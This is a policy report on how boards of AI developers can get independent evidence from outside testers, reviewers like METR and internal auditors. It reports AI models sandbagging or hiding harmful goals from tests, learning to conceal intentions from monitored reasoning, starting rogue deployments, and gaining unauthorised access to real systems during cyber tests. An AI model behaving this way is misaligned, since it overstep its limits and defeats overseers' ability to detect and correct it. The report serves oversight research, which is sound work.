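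Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's open model Gemma misdescribed a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers gave two items in the code neutral names, Gemma made the error only once in 30 attempts. They then asked other AI models to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour, and gave them three tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. Karvonen had helped develop one of the tools, so he had little reason to want this result.

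The models making the predictions were not allowed to try the changes, because that would have revealed the answer. An overseer's expert has no such restriction, so if she wants to know why a model did something odd, she can often change one detail of the prompt and run it again. A full investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2. But it starts with a behaviour that someone has already noticed, so it can't replace a search for hidden behaviours.

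The value of deeper access also depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. In a later study, from November 2026, Cen, Goyal and Ho trained simulated auditors of different sizes on three tasks, varying how many queries each could make and how much of the model's internals it could see. For estimating whether a model treated two groups differently on average, more queries and a larger auditor mattered more than access to the internals.

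Internal access was decisive in a task where the company might cheat by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different query. This could matter to a board whose expert has to send queries through the company's staff, though the models in this task were very small. To detect lies by full-sized language models, the auditors needed to see at least one internal layer. With kinds of lies they had not trained on, seeing more layers did not always help.

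Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes substitute one resource for another, such as by running more queries when auditors have less access. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, had written in January that different kinds of access did not appear to be interchangeable. Both could be right, because more queries can give a more precise estimate of a model's average behavior but may never include the rare input that triggers a hidden one.

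### Grading the access

A board told that "external experts tested the model" still needs to know what those experts could do. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which they match to standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safeguards and with visible reasoning | Basic facts about training data and the company's own tests, and details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
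| AL2 | Also fine-tuning and word probabilities | Also a detailed account of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Also full access to activations and filters | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A major jump in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

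Testers often get less time than even the lowest level requires. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 a year later. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for the leading companies. In January they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access to a proprietary model, so they treat AL3 as experimental.

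A single grade can hide a weakness in one column. An expert might be able to read a model's activations but have only three days to do it, and Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators usually need more time when they have more access. A board would do better to ask for a grade in each column.

### What deeper access costs

The most obvious drawback of giving testers more access is the security risk. A tester could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, or leak what they learned about weaknesses in the filters. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks by keeping the model on their own computers, limiting and recording what testers do, and using temporary accounts or supervised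 rooms. These measures take staff time, and some companies may lack staff experienced in running them.

Testing also takes time. Twenty business days can delay a launch, and the company may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply. In the sandbagging exercise, investigators prepared many of their methods in advance and had 240 person-hours for five models, but still misjudged most of them. Few boards could find a team with the same skills.

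Someone then has to explain the findings to the directors. In AuditBench, the AI investigator sometimes had the right evidence and still missed the behaviour. One model had been trained to become more and more cheerful during a conversation. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If a trained investigator can misread a plain description, a director is unlikely to do better with a list of features from a model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that one of their tools, which describes activations in ordinary English, almost never linked a behaviour to its cause, even when it mentioned both.

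Evidence from inside a model can also look more convincing than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) checks for this by testing both genuine internal evidence and evidence in the same format from the wrong case. If reviewers find the mismatched evidence just as persuasive, they are responding to its technical appearance. A board's expert could try the same check on herself before presenting her findings. The sandbagging exercise had a simpler safeguard. Investigators could win outright only if a referee rated the evidence for each accusation at least four out of seven for legibility.

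### When testers lose access

Even black-box access depends on the developer's permission. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, although similar US organisations had received access. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

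Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving out AISI. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report, says the company declined to comment. The week before, Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked it to hold the model back.

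Later reports supported their suspicion. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that AISI published a letter saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1. Other reports said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that by 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

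The White House restored Britain's access to new AI models for safety tests in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

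A company that loses one outside tester may still give access to others. On 9 September, while the dispute over AISI was in the news, Anthropic promised the organisation that had reviewed OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents "wide-ranging access", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). That earlier review was itself limited, since the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

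A board has more influence over its own company than a foreign institute does, but its experts could be shut out too. The export restrictions that the US imposed on Anthropic's models in June applied to all foreign nationals, including those working for American AI companies. A committee that relied on one foreign expert to query the model would have lost its only direct source of evidence until the government lifted the restrictions. A committee could prepare by naming a second expert and requiring one of the two to test the final version before release.

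## Outside reviewers with access to internal evidence

An expert can learn how a model behaves by querying it, but she needs access to the company's records to learn how staff answered a survey, what the company rewarded during training or how many incidents it has logged. METR has had such access at Anthropic several times since 2025, on terms that varied considerably, and had some at three other developers in early 2026.

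### A checklist and a changed answer

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team and sample data from behaviour tests. It also saw the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy.

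METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions and asked the company to confirm or reject each one, with a short explanation. Two of the assumptions were that nobody had seen the model try to do badly on a test, and that METR knew of every special tool or setting that brought out extra ability. A checklist like this makes omissions harder, because a manager who wants to hide an awkward fact has to write something false instead of just leaving the fact out. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers so they could spot mistakes.

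One item concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model during training for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to keep the intentions but stop writing them down, which makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence that it has none. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

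Anthropic may well have believed its first answer, so its staff may not have hidden anything. A director who asked the same managers would probably have heard the same answer. METR learned more because it knew why the answer mattered and asked for the evidence behind it.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. The method is good, but by the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, which is a tiny sample. That person's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. If one in five knowledgeable employees would have contradicted the company, a single interview had an 80% chance of missing all of them. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into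 earlier models.

METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. Its main doubt was that Opus 4 might do "instinctual" reasoning about harmful aims without writing any of it down. An earlier draft of the review had six significant objections and 17 minor ones. The published version had three significant objections and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems.

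### Agreeing with the rating but not the argument

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report on Opus 4.6, including five passages it cut from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also had its own measurements of the model's abilities, so it did not depend wholly on Anthropic's evidence.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it rated one of the four main claims behind that conclusion "uncertain". The claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. Besides worrying that the model could recognise tests, METR thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of what the model could do by itself, because Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff. A manager could truthfully tell the board that METR had agreed with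 the rating without mentioning that METR doubted part of the case for it.

Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. The company had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, and it told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. People at Anthropic had then checked those tasks and found nothing worse than in the rest, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed problems with an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model was probably less capable of this than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but METR also thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

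METR also noticed that Anthropic's low rating depended on an unstated assumption, that no other AI developer would use Claude widely with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. Such use would give the model more opportunities for sabotage. METR wanted Anthropic to state this assumption. A board could easily monitor it, since it concerns who the company's customers are, but only if someone writes it down.

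Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR listed all eight in an appendix. A director can use that list to see which arguments Anthropic had to fix and to check whether she had relied on the earlier version.

In May, METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. The review criticised the staff survey, and METR (2026) promised a further version if Anthropic's final changes affected METR's opinions.

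### Four companies at once

METR conducted a broader review for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each one on what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

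METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to stop them. It expected agents to be able to start more robust ones within months.

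This kind of review suits a board better than a review of one model, because directors are also responsible for what happens between launches, including internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

METR disclosed that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Omitting such claims is ordinary editing, but METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected its judgment calls. Outsiders cannot tell which omissions were ordinary editing and which were influenced by those relationships.

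A director at one of the four companies could not tell from the public report whether her company was doing worse than its rivals. The private report might help, but METR's summary of the project does not mention directors, so she may have to ask management for it.

### Two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with very different access to internal evidence. For the review of the misalignment section, published on 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues used only the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". For the review of the automated research section, published on 5 November, METR had a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, which it was using to study how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

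In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz writes that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's most consequential disagreement was over whether Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early warning threshold, and it came from the review with more access.

The two reviews covered different subjects, so the difference in access may not explain the difference in findings. But the pace of research is hard to judge from a finished report. Someone checking management's estimate needs the data that went into it, and preferably other data that management didn't use.

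### Who controls publication

The companies' power over what METR could publish has not shrunk steadily.

| METR's review | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Review the text before publication, on the understanding that this was to protect confidential information | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Veto or redact | METR made one minor objection less revealing |
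| Automated research, May 2026 | Veto | METR published two versions |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Withdraw silently or redact its own information, but not veto the report | Companies removed some supporting detail |
| Misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Veto or redact | METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| Automated research, 5 November 2026 | Redact non-public information | METR described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |

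A published review can still be useful even if the company could have vetoed it. If METR would write the same words with or without the veto, its agreement is equally informative in both cases. But when no review appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the company blocked a critical one or never asked for a review. Allowing companies to withdraw silently creates the same problem. Readers know that four companies completed the exercise in early 2026, but not whether a fifth started it and withdrew.

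A reviewer may also soften its criticism to avoid a veto. To address this, METR stated in its October 2025 and October 2026 reviews that Anthropic's checks had not changed METR's conclusions. In its March review, METR wrote that it wanted to remove the general veto and allow companies only to make redactions. The October review was again subject to the veto because METR's reviewers had started work under older terms. They expected later reviews to have different terms.

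Directors can ask management for every outside review the company has received, including drafts and any it decided not to publish, so they do not have to accept the same uncertainty as the public.

### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Most of METR's reviews happened because a company agreed to them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), however, requires a full outside review in one situation, when the Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over its threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with the company.

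The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that the redactions are that serious. But the requirement also depends on Anthropic's conclusion about the threshold, which management reaches first. This is probably the early warning threshold that METR had in mind in November. If so, management's judgment may have kept the requirement from applying just when outsiders had begun to doubt that judgment. To its credit, Anthropic arranged the reviews anyway, but it was then free to negotiate weaker terms than its policy sets for a full review.

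The Long-Term Benefit Trust can avoid both conditions by requesting a review, which Anthropic must then arrange, in public or in private. The trust had not requested one when Mowshowitz wrote about the August report. METR's statements of the terms for its October and November reviews mention only Anthropic, so there is still no public sign that the trust has made a request, though it could have requested a private review without outsiders knowing.

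Anthropic must also consult the board about the choice of reviewers and get the trust's approval. Reviewers need experience with tests of dangerous capabilities, and especially with the ways such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company.

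These rules deal with the obvious conflicts. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose incentives make them likely to be candid. For example, a team's revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, though this wording still allows heavy dependence. METR could satisfy every rule and still have a reason to soften its criticism, because it needs a company's permission to examine its records. METR's *Updates* page reports that the group raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but funding does not remove the need for permission.

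Once a full review begins, the terms are fairly strong. Anthropic may withhold parts of the report from reviewers only for legal reasons, and it expects to spend time answering their questions. Reviewers must assess the evidence and reasoning, explain any disagreement, recommend ways to reduce the risk and judge whether the redactions in the public version are fair. They can publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

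The weakest part is the timing, since reviewers have 30 days to comment on a report that the board and trust already have. Both of METR's reviews of the August report came out at least seven weeks after Anthropic published it, and directors may have finished discussing it by then. It would be better to have the outside review first, but that would delay the report, perhaps by a month, which is a long time for a company that releases models as often as Anthropic does. It is possible, though, since METR commented on drafts of the pilot report and the Opus 4.6 report in time for Anthropic to revise them.

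### The fourth incident

An outside review can be useful even before the reviewer reads anything. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed the three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 2 September, after the company had answered an earlier letter. He complained that it had not fully answered whether these three incidents were the only ones. He also noted that Anthropic began checking its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in its reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

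A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts because there were so many and the company wanted to report quickly. The agent missed a set of tests in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which Anthropic had asked to review the incidents independently. The set contained a January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

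Anthropic had earlier said the first incident was in April, so the new one put the start of the problem about three months earlier. Anthropic does not say which day in August staff found the missing transcripts, so it is unclear whether anyone knew about them when the company replied to Casar on 24 August.

Staff checked whether the set of transcripts was complete because they had to hand over all of them. If Anthropic had given METR only the July findings and asked whether the analysis was sound, METR might have confirmed three incidents in good faith.

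Anthropic then ran a much wider search, scanning roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the search works, but both searches could have missed the same kind of incident.

### What a second opinion is worth

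An outside opinion should reassure a board less if the reviewer would make the same mistakes as management. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being above a dangerous threshold. Management gives the all-clear to 95% of models below the threshold and 60% of those above it. An outside reviewer, who has separate evidence and makes unrelated mistakes, gives it to 90% of models below the threshold and 20% of those above it. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 such models.

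| | Crossed | Not crossed | Chance that a model has crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Management gives the all-clear | 600 | 8,550 | 6.6% |
| The outside reviewer gives it too | 120 | 7,695 | 1.5% |

Management's all-clear lowers the estimated risk only slightly, because management would often give it even if there were a problem. The reviewer's all-clear then lowers that estimate by more than three-quarters.

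The board would learn even more if the reviewer disagreed. Of the models that management clears, the reviewer would object to 480 that have crossed the threshold and 855 that have not. A model the reviewer objects to therefore has a 36% chance of having crossed the threshold, up from 6.6%. Most of the objections would be false alarms, but a board would be foolish to ignore them. This is a good reason for directors to hear an outside reviewer's objections as well as its conclusion.

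At the other extreme, a reviewer might read exactly what management read and always reach the same conclusion. It would clear all 600 dangerous models and all 8,550 safe ones that management had cleared, so its approval would add no information, and the chance that a cleared model is dangerous would stay at 6.6%.

Real reviews probably fall in between. Suppose the papers the reviewer sees lack the crucial evidence for half of the dangerous models that management clears. The reviewer clears all of those and catches 80% of the other half, as before. In total, it clears 360 dangerous models instead of 120, and a model that both management and the reviewer have cleared has about a 4.5% chance of being dangerous.

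The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was more exposed to this problem than the November review because it was based on the Risk Report alone, so their evidence lacked anything the company had overlooked in writing the report. Rereading the same evidence can still help, because an outsider may notice a bad argument that management has grown used to. METR, for example, found the weaknesses in Anthropic's staff survey mainly by thinking harder about what the answers could show.

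Nobody knows the true figures for METR or any other reviewer. METR has so far agreed each time that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. It may well have been right, but that record cannot show how often METR would object to a dangerous model. METR has also criticised the reasoning, and said in November that Anthropic might already have passed a threshold. Those criticisms are better evidence of its independence than its agreement on the rating.

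### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that autumn, METR embedded a team at Anthropic, and OpenAI reached agreements with four assessors.

An evaluator who works inside a company can see evidence before management chooses what to report. She can follow up something odd in a log the same day, or ask the engineer who ran a test why it stopped early. This should make her less likely to make the same mistakes as management. It should also help her answer questions that nobody thought to put on a checklist.

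An embedded evaluator who works with the safety team every day may come to share its assumptions, and she will know that the company can end the arrangement. She also becomes a more attractive target for thieves. According to METR's list of updates, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation with access to the records of several leading AI developers will have much more to lose.

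The companies have said more about what these evaluators can see than about whom they report to, and there is no public sign that any of them reports to the directors instead of management. METR's accounts of its 2025 and March 2026 reviews describe discussions with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and in comments on drafts, but no meeting with the board or trust. Directors could read METR's published findings, which would at least protect them from a slanted summary. But they would be reading the redacted version, even though they are entitled to know far more about their company than the public is.

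Anthropic's trust could change this without waiting for a new policy by requesting a private review and asking the reviewer to present it in person. At either company, directors could also ask embedded evaluators which of their requests management had refused or not yet answered. Anthropic has already answered METR's checklist of ten assumptions. METR could not publish the answers, including the one that turned out to need correcting, but nothing in its account suggests that Anthropic's directors could not read them.

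## Internal audit as a separate channel to the board

METR could read Anthropic's records only with Anthropic's permission. Many companies also employ internal auditors, who check management's work throughout the year and report their findings to the directors. Internal audit is now standard at listed companies, financial firms and public institutions, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). People also use the term loosely for any check by a company's own staff, so a director who hears that management "audited the model internally" should ask whom the auditors report to.

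### Where a safety team fits

The Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA, is a global association for the profession. Its three lines model separates the people who take risks from those who help manage them and those who check how well both groups are doing. The teams at an AI developer fit it roughly like this:

| Line | Job | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Makes and runs the product, and owns its risks | Teams that train and deploy models |
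| Second | Supports, monitors and challenges the people taking the risks | Teams that run evaluations, write the safety framework and advise on release |
| Third | Tells the board whether it can trust the other two | Auditors who do none of that work |

The IIA replaced its Three Lines Model paper in July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. In its commentary *The Three Lines in 2026*, the software vendor Protecht finds no material change from the 2020 version.

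Suppose a safety team gives a model five attempts at each task, scores the results and recommends release to the chief executive. If a director later asks whether five attempts were enough, the team has to judge its own choice, which its recommendation relied on. Under the rules of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), auditors must not make management's decisions or give assurance on work they are responsible for, or were until recently.

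Letting the safety team report directly to the board would help, but it would not make its members auditors. The IIA accepts that risk staff may report to directors, and some regulators require this at banks. But the IIA still describes such staff as "never fully independent from management", because their advice is part of how management decides.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team comes closer to internal audit. Its job is to show how the company's safety methods could fail, and it published its criticisms of the company's pilot sabotage report. But there is no public sign that Anthropic's board appoints the team's leader or chooses what the team examines.

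### What makes the channel independent

Internal auditors are usually employees, so their independence depends on who controls their jobs. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' model, the board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves and funds the work plan, and meets with them without management present. Auditors also have access to any people and data they need.

An auditor whom the chief executive can dismiss risks her job with every critical report. If management sets her work plan, she may spend the year auditing travel expenses and never look at a safety evaluation. If she receives company shares, she could lose money by delaying a launch, even if the board decided how many she got.

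The audit plan should also include the papers directors read. In Britain, the Chartered IIA advises financial firms that internal auditors' scope should include the information presented to the board, though auditors should not second-guess the board's decisions. In its *Internal Audit Code of Practice*, the Chartered IIA likewise asks auditors to assess whether management reports significant risks appropriately.

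An internal auditor could have caught the Risk Report's inaccurate sentence about Anthropic's staff survey by comparing it with the 16 answers. She would not have needed to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher.

### Schuett's proposal

Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, first applied the three lines model to AI companies in general, arguing that it could expose gaps in responsibility for managing risks. He then argued for internal audit specifically in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). A chief auditor tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks.

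He gives several reasons why a developer's evaluations might mislead and suggests what auditors could do about each. The company may never have tested for a particular ability, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and find out what other developers run. Laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary use, so auditors could try to predict later results from early ones. The people who build a model may also play down a worrying result, so auditors could sit in on the discussion and challenge biased readings. If auditors had the technical skill, they could also test whether a model was hiding what it can do.

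Schuett also proposes that auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A pause is expensive, so staff have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate, and may comply only on paper. Auditors could discover this by attending meetings and interviewing staff.

One of the three main objections Schuett considers is that audit delays releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months. He replies that rushed releases are costly too, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a demonstration. That example is rather weak, because auditors who check risk management might never have looked at a product demonstration.

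Senior managers can also influence auditors informally, regardless of formal reporting lines. Schuett proposes using outside reviewers as well to address this. Finally, the value of internal audit depends on the auditors' ability and willingness to find problems, and few people know both auditing and AI.

Adding reviewers creates a further problem, since a board that receives many separate reports may tire of them and miss the gaps between them. Schuett recommends that reviewers use the same terms and combine their reports where appropriate. Common terms would help, but a combined report could do harm if its writers settled their differences first, because directors would not learn of the disagreements they most need to know about.

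### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had all three lines in 2012, when it lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers can repay their debts. A trader in its Chief Investment Office had built up positions so large that rivals called him the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) is the account of these events by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

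Banks commonly measure trading risk by "value at risk", an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. In January 2012, the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit. JPMorgan temporarily raised the limit and hurried through a new model that the office wanted. The new model cut the office's reported value at risk from $132 million to $66 million without making the positions any safer. In the first three months of the year, the office's portfolio tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion.

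JPMorgan's task force (2013) later found an error in the spreadsheets behind the new model. To measure how much a rate had moved, the formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 120, the correct answer was 20/110, or about 18%, but the spreadsheet gave 20/220, or about 9%. The task force could not tell when the error was introduced, so the error may not explain the whole fall.

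| Line | What it did |
|---|---|
| Traders' office | Developed the model that measured its own risk |
| Risk staff | Approved the model despite its reliance on manual spreadsheets, and let the office exceed its risk limits more than 330 times in four months |
| Internal auditors | Rated the office's controls "needs improvement" on 30 March, after the traders had built up the positions |

The US bank regulator later judged JPMorgan's auditing of these trades ineffective. The bank had auditors, but the Securities and Exchange Commission found that senior managers had still failed to keep the board's audit committee properly informed about problems with the office's valuations.

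Earlier notice of the change of model would probably have helped most. A director who saw both $132 million and $66 million for the same portfolio would have wanted to know why the figures differed. An AI developer's board could ask for the same kind of comparison whenever the company changes how it runs or scores a test. Management would report the AI model's results under both the old and new methods, and an auditor would confirm that nobody had dropped the old method because its results were inconvenient.

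### When auditors help

Schuett cites fairly encouraging research on ordinary companies that links internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. Most of these findings are associations, though, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to pay for good auditors. Abbott and colleagues (2016), whom he also cites, stress that independence and competence matter jointly. This makes sense, because an independent auditor who cannot follow an evaluation will miss its flaws, while an expert who fears the chief executive may keep quiet about them.

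He also draws on work by Merhout and Havelka (2008) on what makes audits of computer systems succeed. Auditors need a method, a clear scope, enough time, support from senior managers, quick and honest answers, and help in adapting when the company reorganises. AI developers look weak on several of these because there is no established method for auditing frontier AI, release deadlines leave little time, and the companies reorganise often.

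Critics of the three lines model complain that it blurs responsibility. The governance writer Norman Marks points out in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines* that an information security team both runs controls and advises others on them, so it seems to belong to two lines. He doubts that the model changes any board decisions.

Each group may also relax because it expects another to catch the problem. Suppose a careful safety team misses 20% of serious flaws. If an equally careful auditor checks separately, together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if each relies on the other and catches only half, they miss 25% (0.5 × 0.5), more than the safety team would miss working carefully alone. A board can reduce this danger by making one executive accountable for each risk and keeping the auditors out of that role.

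### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar structure. Its eighth commitment is for companies to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and assuring the board or a similar independent body that the whole process is adequate. The Code lists an internal audit function as one way to provide this assurance but does not require one.

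Gomez and colleagues note that many frontier developers have committed to the Code, and that it lets them choose who does the assessing. A company could therefore meet this commitment without hiring an auditor. It could also reject the Code, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for these models in August 2026.

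The Code normally requires a company to send regulators an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. A board could require its own copy on the same day.

### What developers have now

Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function, though he acknowledged that some might have one under another name. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about these companies' governance as a whole. Most outside checks covered particular models or ordinary information security.

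Anthropic has parts of such a system. Its board and trust receive colleagues' criticisms of each Risk Report. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy also let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. These reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who regularly told the board about serious cases and overall trends. Complaints about the officer could go to a director instead.

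That exception is sensible, but it may be too narrow. The officer also approves the company's risk assessments with the chief executive. An employee who thinks an assessment is wrong may not be accusing the officer of misconduct, so her complaint could go to the same officer who approved the assessment. An auditor who reported to the board would not have that conflict.

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require its corporation's board to have an Audit & Risk committee of independent directors. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose who sits on the committee and how the board decides whether a director is independent. These disclosures matter because two recently appointed directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

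Audit committees usually oversee a company's auditors. At OpenAI, the audit committee belongs to the corporation, while the Safety and Security Committee, which has the clearest power to delay a model, belongs to the nonprofit. If auditors found a flaw in a safety test and told only the audit committee, the Safety and Security Committee might not hear about it. OpenAI could avoid this by having its auditors report safety findings to both committees.

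Outside auditors may soon have a larger role. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. How useful it is to directors will depend largely on whether the auditor reports to the board committee or to the executives, and on whether the committee can choose what the auditor examines.

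### Staff who go to the board themselves

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They then published an open letter to the company's directors, its Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies. According to Financial Express, they wrote that the dismissals had left colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what they could discuss with outside safety experts. They also urged OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor what advanced models are doing.

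OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said there had been a significant breach of trust that went beyond what they had disclosed in their letter, but gave no details. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it had never dismissed anyone for that.

The researchers deny mishandling information outside established procedures or leaking to the press. According to Wang, OpenAI told her she had lost her job for accessing an executive's email inbox. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked for its removal, and that she told the executive at once when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. Korbak believed the rules allowed him to talk to outside evaluators during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The letter adds that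 Balesni had coordinated with directors and executives and had their support.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Directors could find out, but if they rely on the investigation's summary, they are again depending on management, this time for an account of people who had criticised it. An internal auditor could read the evidence for them and check whether other employees had done similar things and kept their jobs, which would be a good test of whether the company applied its rules evenly.

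Schuett suggests that auditors could be the contact point for such staff from the start. Auditors work inside the company, so an employee can show them confidential material without leaking it, and they can take the matter to the board. He concedes that this is not a typical job for auditors.

A contact point works only if people trust it. The EU Code's signs of a healthy attitude to risk include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use. A board could commission such a survey itself and compare results from before and after the dismissals.

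### Whether auditors could find the expertise
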